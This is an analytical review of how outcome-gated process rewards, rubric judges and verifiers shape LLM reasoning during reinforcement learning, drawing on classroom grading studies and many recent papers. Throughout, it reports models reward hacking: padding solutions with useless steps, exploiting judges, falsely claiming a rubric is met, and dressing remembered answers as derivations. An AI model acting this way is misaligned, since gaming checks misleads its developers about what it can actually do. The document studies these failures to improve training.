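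At Cornell, students under strict grading reported spending 2.6 hours a week on homework, compared with 4.3 in the ordinary section, where written homework counted towards the grade. They spent slightly more time on other study (2.3 hours against 1.7), so their total was about an hour lower. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measured tasks predicts a shift like this when one task is no longer rewarded. Most students in one discussion group left the homework until the week before the exam and then did it with the solutions open, which is close to the habit the scheme was supposed to discourage.

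Near the end of the course, 18 of 38 students in the strict section described starting a new problem by forming a plan, compared with 15 of 43 in the other section. The instructors hoped for this difference, but with so few answers it could easily be chance. Under strict grading, more students called the course more stressful than their other classes, and more also called it less stressful. Several students at Cornell and the Naval Academy liked having to relearn what they had missed but disliked having an exam that lasted a week or more.

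The prediction that students will guess when only right answers earn marks is harder to check. Students in Pawliczek's strict section gave fewer impossible answers, but this may not be evidence against the prediction, because strict scoring gave no credit for a partly right guess and those students may have understood more. At Michigan State, a correct guess alone couldn't earn full marks because the rubric also required a supporting solution.

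## Training models with process rewards that depend on a correct answer

Developers can test a grading scheme more directly than teachers can, by training copies of one model under different rewards and giving them the same exam. Several groups have tested rewards that count the process score only when the final answer is correct. Models trained this way have generally outscored models trained with rewards that simply add the process score, but often by only a handful of test problems.

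### Steps that earned reward without helping

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained copies of a small model on competition mathematics. One copy received a reward only for right answers. Another also received a process reward, which was the sum of a second model's correctness scores for each step of the solution. The copy with the process reward ended up less accurate.

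Because the step scores were added up and even a useless step scored above zero, a longer solution nearly always earned more. The model learned to write many short steps, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 and so on. The solution began with sensible steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and later included steps such as "nothing" (0.13). Its total was 146.42, while a right answer was worth 1.

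Gao and colleagues confirmed the weakness without any training. They padded correct solutions by either repeating a step from the middle or adding nonsense at the end. The padded versions got much higher total rewards than the originals.

They proposed two fixes, both of which made training more stable. One subtracts a threshold from every step's score and caps the result at zero, so a good step gets no reward and a bad one gets a negative reward. The other rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the scores cancel when these rewards are added up, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes.

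An outcome gate would have stopped the model from earning reward by padding wrong answers. But the model could still have added a hundred needless steps to a right answer and been rewarded for each, so a gated scheme also needs a cap on the process score.

### How ReCode trains its judge

ReCode, Fan and colleagues' scheme for training models to write programs, has both a gate and a ceiling. The outcome is whether a program passes all its tests, and the process score is a judge's rating of the reasoning the model wrote before the program.

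Large models are too slow and expensive to judge every sampled answer during training, so Fan and colleagues trained a smaller one to do it. They had a model with 32 billion parameters write reasoning for coding problems, then rewrite it to make it better or worse. A better version might leave out a redundant step or fill a gap in the logic. A worse one might misstate a constraint, skip a necessary step, or stop before the conclusion.

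This gives pairs in which one version should be better than the other: improved and original, original and worsened, or improved and worsened. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, gives each version a score s, and training minimizes

loss = −log σ(s of the better version − s of the worse version)

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better version leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The judge therefore learns from comparisons, and nobody has to decide what separates a 7 out of 10 from an 8.

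Fan and colleagues tested ReCode's judge on 219 pairs of model-written reasoning, each with one sound and one flawed example, which two of the researchers had checked by hand. The judge preferred the sound reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge of the same size trained to reproduce numerical ratings scored 57.7%, and DeepSeek-V3, the best of the much larger models they tried, scored 66.9%. The judge's task during training may be harder than this test, since the gate uses its scores only to rank programs that have already passed.

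### The reward, and what it teaches when every program passes

The ReCode reward is

reward = format + outcome + outcome × process

The format and outcome scores are each 0 or 1, and the process score is between 0 and 1. A correctly formatted program that fails a test earns 1, and one that passes every test earns between 2 and 3.

If every sampled program passes, each gets 2 from the format and outcome rewards, so only the process reward separates them. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the program must decide whether a number is a perfect square. The reasoning from a model trained without the process reward left out negative numbers, and the judge gave it 0.06. The ReCode model's reasoning covered them at the outset and scored 0.22. The first model's program passed a basic set of tests but failed a stricter one.

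Suppose training had used only the basic tests, and seven of eight sampled programs mishandled negative numbers. An outcome reward would have been the same for all eight. Under ReCode, the program that handles negative numbers correctly scores 2.22 and the others score 2.06, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. The process score can therefore make up for weak tests if the judge catches errors that the tests miss.

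### What ReCode gained

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with and without the process reward. The average below covers nine scores from four families of coding tests. The other rows show results on one of these, LiveCodeBench, by difficulty.

| Programs that passed (%) | Before training | Outcome reward | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine scores | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
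| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

The percentages fit a test of 41 easy, 53 medium and 72 hard problems. If so, the model trained with ReCode solved four more easy problems and three more medium ones than the model trained with the outcome reward, but no more hard ones. A gate could be expected to produce this pattern because it rewards good reasoning least where the model rarely succeeds, but seven problems are too few to establish it.

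The ReCode model also wrote 23% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the model trained on outcomes alone, so it wasn't padding its reasoning to get a higher score from the judge. The scheme helped in mathematics too, where the average over three tests rose from 48.0 with an outcome reward to 51.5. The score on one of the three didn't change, and on another the gain from 26.7% to 33.3% is two problems out of 30.

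It isn't obvious why rewarding better reasoning produces this many more working programs. When Fan and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning in about 33,000 solutions, 27% of those with flawless reasoning passed their tests, compared with 23% of those with flawed reasoning. With so many solutions, the difference is real, but it is small. The extra training signal from groups in which every program passes may contribute as much to the gain as the link between reasoning and correctness.

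### Hard gate, soft gate and plain addition

Fan and colleagues tested what the gate contributes by training the same model under two looser rewards and tracking its performance on LiveCodeBench over 500 training steps. One reward added the process score whether or not the program worked. The other, a soft gate, multiplied the process score by the share of tests the program passed, so a program that failed one test in ten kept 90% of its process score.

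Both did worse than the hard gate, and plain addition did worst. With plain addition, the process score nearly reached its maximum within the first 50 steps while performance on the coding problems stalled. With the hard gate, the process score rose slowly and stayed moderate.

Addition did this damage even though it never ranked a failing program above a passing one. With ReCode's weights, a failing program with perfect reasoning and a passing program with the worst possible reasoning both score 2. The harm probably came from groups in which every program failed. In such a group, addition reinforces whichever failing program the judge scores highest, and this judge gives high scores readily.

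These comparisons used one model and one judge, and Fan and colleagues did not test any model with more than 7 billion parameters. A better judge might make addition less harmful.

### The same comparison on 46 problems

Tu and colleagues made a similar comparison using H²R, their training scheme for three-part mathematics problems whose last part is usually a proof. Its gated reward is 0 for a wrong answer and between 0.7 and 1.0 for a right one, depending on the judge's rating. H²R also puts solutions to the first two parts into the model's prompt as hints during training and removes them for the test.

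They had 151 problems, of which 105 were for training and 46 for testing.

| Gate | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 46 | Wrong answers with a high process rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The model trained with the hard gate solved three more problems than the one trained with no gate. A score near 40% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Three hard-gated runs that differed only in their random starting point solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. Other choices of weight and rating scale with the hard gate gave accuracies as low as 39.4%, almost the same as with no gate.

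The last column gives what Tu and colleagues call the rate of reward hacking. Under a hard gate, this rate is zero by definition, whatever the model writes, so the zero doesn't show that the model stopped writing persuasive wrong proofs.

Because their groups contain only two answers, the gate could have mattered only when both were wrong. The judge's instructions cap the rating of a wrong answer at 3, so even without the gate a wrong answer gets a reward of at most 0.3, while a right one always gets at least 0.7. If one answer is right and the other wrong, GRPO therefore gives them +1 and −1 with or without the gate. The gate also changes nothing when both answers are right. When both are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair if the gate is used, but otherwise learns to prefer the proof that the judge rated higher.

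Most of H²R's overall improvement seems to come from the hints. When Tu and colleagues kept the gated reward but gave the model hints for other problems, it did about as well as a model trained with no hints. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, reached 21.7% accuracy with hints for other problems, 19.6% with no hints, and 34.8% with relevant hints written by another model.

### Using the process score only when every answer is wrong

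*VeriGate* reverses the gate and uses the process score only when every answer in a group is wrong. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the model learns only from whether each answer is right. When all are right, it learns nothing. This looks like a bad idea if ungated process scores do their damage in groups of wrong answers.

The motive is that groups with no right answer are common. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got every answer in the group wrong for 45.6% of the problems in one mathematics training set and 82.9% in a harder set. After one pass through the data with ordinary GRPO, these shares had fallen only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

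VeriGate also gives each step its own number rather than scoring the whole answer with one number. A step's number is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and GRPO's formula then compares these sums across every step in the group. A step therefore gets more credit when the steps after it score well.

The paper tests several versions of the smaller model on six mathematics benchmarks. Their average accuracies are as follows.

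| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| One process score per solution, answers ignored | 10.0% |
| Step-by-step process scores, answers ignored | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Ignoring the answers worked badly when the steps' scores were multiplied into one score for the whole solution. That score climbed during training, while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. The model had learned to produce what the judge used in training scored highly. That judge gave its solutions an average of 0.51, but a second process judge not used in training gave them 0.03. The two judges agreed much more closely on VeriGate's solutions, giving them 0.20 and 0.14.

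*VeriGate* reports average improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, but these are averages of relative gains and sound more impressive than they are. For the larger model, most of the 12% comes from a benchmark on which accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, which would be one extra problem out of 30. Its average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. On the problems the models found hardest, VeriGate got 1.6% of answers right, about the same as the version that ignored the answers.

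Still, the results suggest that process scores on wrong answers don't have to be harmful. The most likely reason is that VeriGate uses them only briefly. Once one answer in a group is right, the reward depends only on whether each answer is correct, so the process score stops reinforcing, on that problem, habits that the judge rates highly but that don't lead to solutions. By contrast, ReCode's additive version always counts the process score.

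VeriGate may have a weakness of the kind Gao and colleagues found. Suppose two wrong solutions have four and eight steps, and the judge gives every step 0.9. The first step gets 3.6 in the short solution and 7.2 in the long one, so training favours the long one. *VeriGate* proves that shifting or rescaling all the scores for a problem by the same amount makes no difference, but longer solutions within a group could still have an advantage.

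### How far bad reasoning should count against a right answer

ReCode and H²R both give a right answer most of the reward before looking at the reasoning. Li and colleagues put more weight on the process in StructReward, and their process score needs no judge at all. A step counts if its result matches one in the reference solution that the model hasn't already used, in the right order, and the process score is the share of the model's steps that count. The full reward is

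reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × share × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

where "consistent" is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. Suppose that the reference solution to the tiling question has the results 18 and 126, and that every response uses the required format.

| Response | Results of its steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Script A | 18, 126 | 1.21 |
| Script D, which adds the sides | 18, 126 | 1.21 |
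| Six strips at £21 each | 21, 126 | 0.78 |
| One step that just states the answer | 126 | 1.21 |
| Script C, with a slip | 18, 116 | 0.10 |

Because the score is a share of the steps the model wrote, padding lowers it, which solves the problem of needless steps. But the formula doesn't penalize leaving steps out. A model that writes its answer as a single step gets full marks for process, while one that shows a valid alternative method loses a third of the reward. Li and colleagues first train the model on examples with three to twelve steps and then penalize it for drifting from that starting point, so it may never learn to skip steps.

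StructReward raised the average score on four benchmarks by 3.6 to 4.4 percentage points over the original models, which came in three sizes. But the full procedure also included the worked examples, extra practice at judging solutions, and solutions with a deliberately planted error. Li and colleagues didn't compare their reward with an outcome reward or remove the gate, so we can't tell from the results what either the process score or the gate contributed.

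Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, go further and let bad reasoning cancel a right answer altogether. Their scheme trains models that answer questions about images, and it multiplies three scores:

reward = 0.9 × (judging × thinking × answer) + 0.1 × format

The judging score is 1 if the model correctly decides whether the question needs detailed reasoning. The thinking score is the average of three yes-or-no checks by another model: whether the logic holds, whether the facts are right, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The answer score measures correctness. A right answer that fails all three checks earns only the 0.1 for format. A response like script D would fail the logic check but might pass the other two, and so score 0.7 out of 1.

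Shu and colleagues compared the product with the plain average of the three scores.

| Benchmark | Answer reward only | Average of three scores | Product of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 47.3 | 46.1 | 49.4 |
| LogicVista | 61.4 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| MMMU | – | 63.8 | 66.1 |

On the two benchmarks with all three results, averaging did slightly worse than using no process score. But averaging is a weak baseline because the answer counts for only a third of the score. A wrong answer with good judging and thinking gets 0.67, while a right answer that fails on both gets 0.33. Under ReCode's additive reward, a wrong answer could never score higher than a right one. The experiment therefore shows that the product beats a badly weighted sum, and a sum that gave most of the weight to the answer might have come closer to the product's results.

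Shu and colleagues also tried replacing the yes-or-no checks with scores between 0 and 1. Models trained with the finer scores did 2.1 to 4.4 points worse on all three benchmarks. They attribute this to the judge, which can't reliably distinguish reasoning that deserves 0.7 from reasoning that deserves 0.8. That explanation is plausible, since GRPO can magnify such small differences.

### A search agent that behaved well and answered badly

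Developers can also make rewards for behaviour depend on a correct answer. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training an agent that searches for documents and then answers a question. The first version of the reward was a weighted sum that gave points for overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and for answers that drew on the documents found. It deducted points for using many searches, repeating searches and issuing malformed commands.

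The agent improved at first, and around step 500 it gave exactly the right answer to an average of 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50 and about 88% of the agent's answers counted as grounded in the documents, but only 19.9% were right. Training broke down around step 1,300, when the responses became too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training broke down again about a hundred steps later.

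Verma then multiplied all the behavioural terms by a gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × behaviour

F1 is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and σ is the same function as in ReCode's judge. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect match. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

This is a soft gate, the kind that did worse than a hard one in ReCode and H²R. The two findings may be compatible, because an answer that shares most of its words with the correct one is often nearly right, while a program that passes nine tests out of ten is still incorrect.

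Three of the four behavioural terms in the formula are penalties, and the gate removes them, along with the reward, when the answer is wrong. As a result, an agent that can't find the answer isn't penalised for repeating the same search twenty times, a side effect Verma doesn't discuss. It might have been better to gate only the reward for using documents and apply the penalties to every answer.

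The evidence is also weaker than the story suggests. It comes from one developer's account of a few runs, and in a later comparison an ungated version of the reward "survives but worse", in Verma's words, so the breakdown wasn't inevitable without a gate. The account is valuable mainly because it records a failure in detail, which published papers seldom do.

### When the outcome check accepts wrong answers

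Every gate described so far depends on a check of whether the outcome is right, and that check can be wrong. Tu and colleagues' method is the most exposed to such errors because one model, o3-mini, judges both whether a proof is correct and how good its process is. It grades against a human-written solution, and it agreed with human graders on 19 of 20 randomly sampled responses. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. On 46 test responses from the best-trained version of one model, o3-mini accepted 19, while two other models accepted 18 and 17.

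An error rate of 5% doesn't stay at 5% during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when a model trains against a check that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. They cite models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Many listed each example's label instead, and the check accepted this because it tested only those examples.

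Let p be the share of responses that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are actually wrong. The reward is p, and the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Suppose that p starts at 0.70 and q at 0.40, so 42% of responses are correct. If training raises p to 0.90 and q to 0.60, the reward has gone up by 20 percentage points, but only 36% of responses are now correct. In general, correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

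p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

Moya and colleagues identify two forces that can push q up. The first grows with q, because when more of the accepted responses are errors, more of the reward comes from errors and training reinforces them more strongly. The second depends on what the responses have in common. If the changes that make a model prefer correct responses to rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely than correct responses, learning the task raises q. This second force can also lower q and outweigh the first, so q doesn't always rise. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell.

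A developer can't detect this by watching training more closely. Moya and colleagues prove that if the check is the only source of information about correctness, the training records look the same whether all the accepted responses are right or some are wrong. Neither collecting more data from the same check nor limiting how far each update can move the model helps. No automatic correction based on those records can guarantee fewer errors without the risk of suppressing correct responses.

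An outcome gate has the same problem because it opens for every response the check accepts. The process judge could help, as it might have with the program that forgot about negative numbers, because its rating adds information the check doesn't have. How much it helps depends on the judge's accuracy and on the design. In SAIL-RL, the judge can reduce the reward for an accepted error almost to nothing if it rates the reasoning entirely unsound. In ReCode, the same error would still receive at least two thirds of the maximum reward. In H²R, the model that has just accepted the proof also rates the process, so the rating is unlikely to catch what the model missed.

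Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses, which means finding out by other means whether they are correct. They use the results to adjust training so that accepted errors become less likely and correct responses more likely. The adjustment has to be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. In their language model experiment, the adjustment reversed the decline in correctness even though they audited only some of the responses.

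## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

Language models often reach correct answers to hard problems by unsound reasoning, as in script D, where adding up the sides of a floor gives the correct price. Many of these correct answers are not coincidences.

### Six kinds of unsound success

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers. They collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems from four tests. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then looked for right answers with faulty reasoning, and the researchers sorted the faults into six kinds.

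| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then states it for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 | 21 |
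| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Script D reaches the correct answer by numerical coincidence. Some kinds of unsound reasoning are much more serious than others. Many examiners would ignore a missing remark about x = 0, but after a Miracle Step nothing on the page supports the answer.

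On harder tests, a larger share of right answers have unsound reasoning. People checked a sample of solutions from this model and a second one trained differently. Among the right answers, the reasoning was unsound in 14% on MATH-500, 41% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME, a contest for strong high-school students), and 53% on OlympiadBench.

Other estimates vary widely, largely because researchers use different standards. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found at least one wrong step in 194 of 388 solutions with right answers. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports low process scores for only 66 of 996 right answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes mismatches between answer and process on MATH-500 as extremely rare, and explains that invalid reasoning seldom reaches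 the right answer when so many wrong ones are possible. That explanation works for random mistakes, but not when the model can narrow down the answer without valid reasoning.

### Answering without reasoning

Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model answer immediately and using a search procedure to list 64 likely candidates. The correct answer was on the list for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other unsound successes. Across all problems, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%, depending on the test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

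The model can therefore often produce the answer without writing any reasoning. Mang and colleagues think the model probably saw many of these problems and their answers in its original training data, so it would start a derivation, get stuck and write down the answer it had memorized. They doubt that the problems were easy, because the model usually fails them even when it reasons, and because OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions that would be hard to guess.

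But they acknowledge that the link to memory is only a correlation. A Miracle Step is a right answer without a derivation, so it will tend to occur on problems where the model can find the answer some other way, such as by an educated guess. In one of their examples, an AIME problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the model's candidates included 1012, 675, 1350 and the correct answer, 809. These are close to a half, a third, two thirds and two fifths of 2024. A model that tries simple fractions of 2024 could produce this list without having seen the answer. Testing on problems written after the model's training data was collected would better distinguish memory from guessing.

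### A judge that marks the whole solution

Mang and colleagues' remedy resembles an exam mark scheme. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem. Its instructions included a sample rubric for proving that a shape is a square, with 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating and verifying the properties the proof needs, and 3 for linking them to the conclusion. The instructions prohibited vague criteria such as "rigor" and required the rubric to accept any valid method. The rubrics also targeted the six kinds of fault, for example by requiring a stated link between one step and the next.

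Gemini then scored a large set of solutions against these rubrics. People who checked 1,320 of the scores thought that 12 were too high and 7 too low. A smaller model learned to imitate the scores, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning with

reward = 1 − |its score − Gemini's score| ÷ 10

so a score of 7 where Gemini gave 9 earned 0.8. This smaller model was the judge. It reads the problem, the rubric and the whole solution, and gives one score from 0 to 10.

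Mang and colleagues compared the rubric judge with two other ways of detecting correct answers reached by unsound reasoning. They used F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. The rubric judge scored 0.69, a model that received the list of six faults but no rubric scored 0.55, and a general judge of reasoning steps scored 0.38. Of the solutions the rubric judge marked 0, 98.2% were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks.

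### Results with the rubric reward

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of the same model for 200 steps, one with an outcome reward and the other with only the rubric score, which was not gated on a correct answer.

Their main measure is Verified Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. Standard Pass@N requires only the right answer. They used Gemini to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

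| AIME 2024, N = 1,024 | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pass@N | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@N | 26.7% | 62.6% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the verified scores correspond to about 8 and 19 of them. With so many attempts, a problem the model solves soundly once in 1,500 tries has about an even chance of counting. The scores show what each model can occasionally do, and someone who asked each question once would see far fewer sound solutions. Still, the rubric-trained model did better on all four tests at every value of N.

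Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so the rubric-trained model might only have learned to write solutions that Gemini scores highly. The human checks make this less likely. Gemini accepted 8 of the 152 solutions from the outcome-trained model that people considered unsound, but only 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model, so this kind of error favoured the outcome-trained model.

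The same checks show a smaller improvement than the headline figures. People judged 251 of the outcome-trained model's right answers sound and 152 unsound. For the rubric-trained model, the numbers were 304 and 153. The rubric-trained model produced about a fifth more sound solutions, but 33% of its right answers were still unsound, compared with 38% for the outcome-trained model.

The kinds of fault changed more. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. These counts leave out solutions to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that a rubric reward couldn't have corrected them. This is questionable because a model that learned to hide its Miracle Steps well enough to get a perfect score would also appear to have fewer of them.

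Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make mistakes. In one example, the rubric-trained model solved a problem correctly and then made a small mistake in an optional check at the end, while the outcome-trained model misunderstood the problem and reached the right answer by coincidence. A judge that checked only whether each solution contained an error would treat the two alike, much as some physics instructors penalized the student who wrote more.

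### Why this reward worked without a gate

This success is surprising because ungated process rewards did worse than gated ones in the experiments by Fan and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues. Mang and colleagues didn't test a gated version of their reward, so any explanation of the difference has to rely on comparing experiments that differ in many ways.

One likely reason is that the rubric already covers much of what a gate checks. Under the sample rubric, a solution with a calculation error loses points for the calculation and probably for the conclusion. A solution with a wrong answer can still earn some points, as script C would, but it will seldom score as high as a correct one. Fan and colleagues' judge read only the problem and the reasoning, not the program that followed, so it couldn't lower its score when the program failed.

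Problem-specific criteria probably help too, since a judge given the steps a solution needs is less likely to accept general signs of care, but they aren't sufficient. Xie and colleagues also had rubrics written for each problem, and trained one model on a single rubric score for the whole response. On AIME 2025, 48.1% of its attempts kept rewriting and rechecking steps, often without finishing. Some rubric items gave a bonus for cross-checking, so the training rewarded this behavior. When the researchers assigned credit to individual steps and normalized the rubric score separately from the outcome reward, the figure fell to 26.5%, and the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

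The judge's training also matters. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges built on the same model and trained on the same solutions. One learned from labels marking the first wrong step. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. When each judge was the only source of reward, models quickly learned to exploit the one trained on labels, while the other resisted exploitation for longer. Training with the judge that used no labels also produced a model 4 percentage points more accurate than training with an outcome reward did, so Mang and colleagues' result isn't the only success without a gate. Surprisingly, the judge with less information was the safer one, which suggests that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions isn't enough to predict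 how it will behave as a reward.

Mang and colleagues trained their judge on solutions from the model trained with the outcome reward. That model had the same starting point as the one the judge later scored, so the judge's training may have covered similar mistakes. However, the judge stayed fixed while the model it scored changed, and the researchers warn that the judge's scores may become less suitable as training continues.

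A longer run might therefore have ended differently. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models trained only on a process judge's scores reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 steps by exploiting the judge. Training with an outcome judge lasted until about step 400, then suddenly collapsed. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a run with both process and outcome rewards that collapsed at step 365. Steps in different experiments involve different amounts of training, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but 200 steps were probably enough to expose the fastest failures and not the slower ones. The run shows that the rubric judge is better than some others, but not that it can do without a gate indefinitely.

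A developer can also use a process reward early in training and then withdraw it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes using both process and outcome rewards to train a model to edit videos. When the weight on the process reward stayed fixed, the outcome reward began to fall after update 30. The model used so much of its allowance on inspecting and reflecting that 44.1% of its attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3% under an outcome reward alone. Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. The final score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone, so the process reward did no lasting harm but improved accuracy only slightly.

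### Shortcuts on hard science questions

In the most recent broad study, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for solutions that used a search, a guess or a remembered result in place of the step the problem was meant to test.

In one physics problem, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, wrote "let's recall known fact", correctly stated that the shape is a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

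| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers that used a shortcut | Right answers without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
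| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 got the most answers right, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini got more right without shortcuts. Some of these differences come from the method. Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 judged the solutions, and a solution was flagged as a shortcut if at least two of them agreed. No model judged its own work, so a solution by one of these three was flagged only if both of the others agreed. This makes their shortcut rates look somewhat lower compared with the other models' rates.

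Newer models don't always take fewer shortcuts. When Ren and colleagues used one outside judge for each model family, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three versions of GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three versions of Gemini. For Claude Opus, the share fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the fourth.

Shortcuts are also much more common on harder problems. Counting wrong answers as well as right ones, the panel found them in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. But the rate was only 16% on one difficult physics test, perhaps because its answers are formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

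Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Those error rates alone don't justify the claim, because a panel with those rates would overcount shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The claim has better support from an earlier judge's results, which rose when the researchers corrected them for the judge's errors. For the three strongest models then in the study, the estimate rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry.

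A more basic problem is that a shortcut in this sense can be sound. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, searched nearby and found six primes that multiply to the right number. This proves the answer, since a number has only one prime factorization. Ren and colleagues still count it as a shortcut because the model didn't use the number theory the problem was meant to test. Scottish examiners make a similar choice when they give no marks for trial and error. This is reasonable when testing a particular skill, but it means the rates in the table aren't rates of unsound reasoning.

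The researchers also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, the models had to name their method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but correct answers without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, though the instructions also led the models to decline some problems they could have solved properly. Ren and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards teach models to guess when they're stuck, as the incentive calculation predicts, but they didn't train a model to test this.

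### Reasoning that convinces the judge

A process score rewards whatever the judge accepts, and judges can accept writing that only resembles a derivation. Ren and colleagues compared an early version of their automated judge with the experts and found that the judge looked for the appearance of rigour, while the experts checked whether the model had done the essential steps. In one case, the judge accepted a model's claim to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

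Training can make this worse because it reinforces whatever the judge scores highly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its responses met the rubric, even when they lacked the required explanation. The judge could still give these responses high scores. In *ScalePRM*, a model failed to solve the problem it was given, then added another problem with its solution and received the full reward.

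A better judge would catch these tricks, but even a perfect one has only the text, so it can't tell a real derivation from the same lines written to justify a remembered answer. The fall in Miracle Steps may therefore mean that the rubric-trained model learned to derive answers it used to recall, or only that it learned to write plausible derivations for them. The rise in Standard Pass@N suggests that at least some of the improvement is real, since better presentation alone wouldn't produce more right answers.

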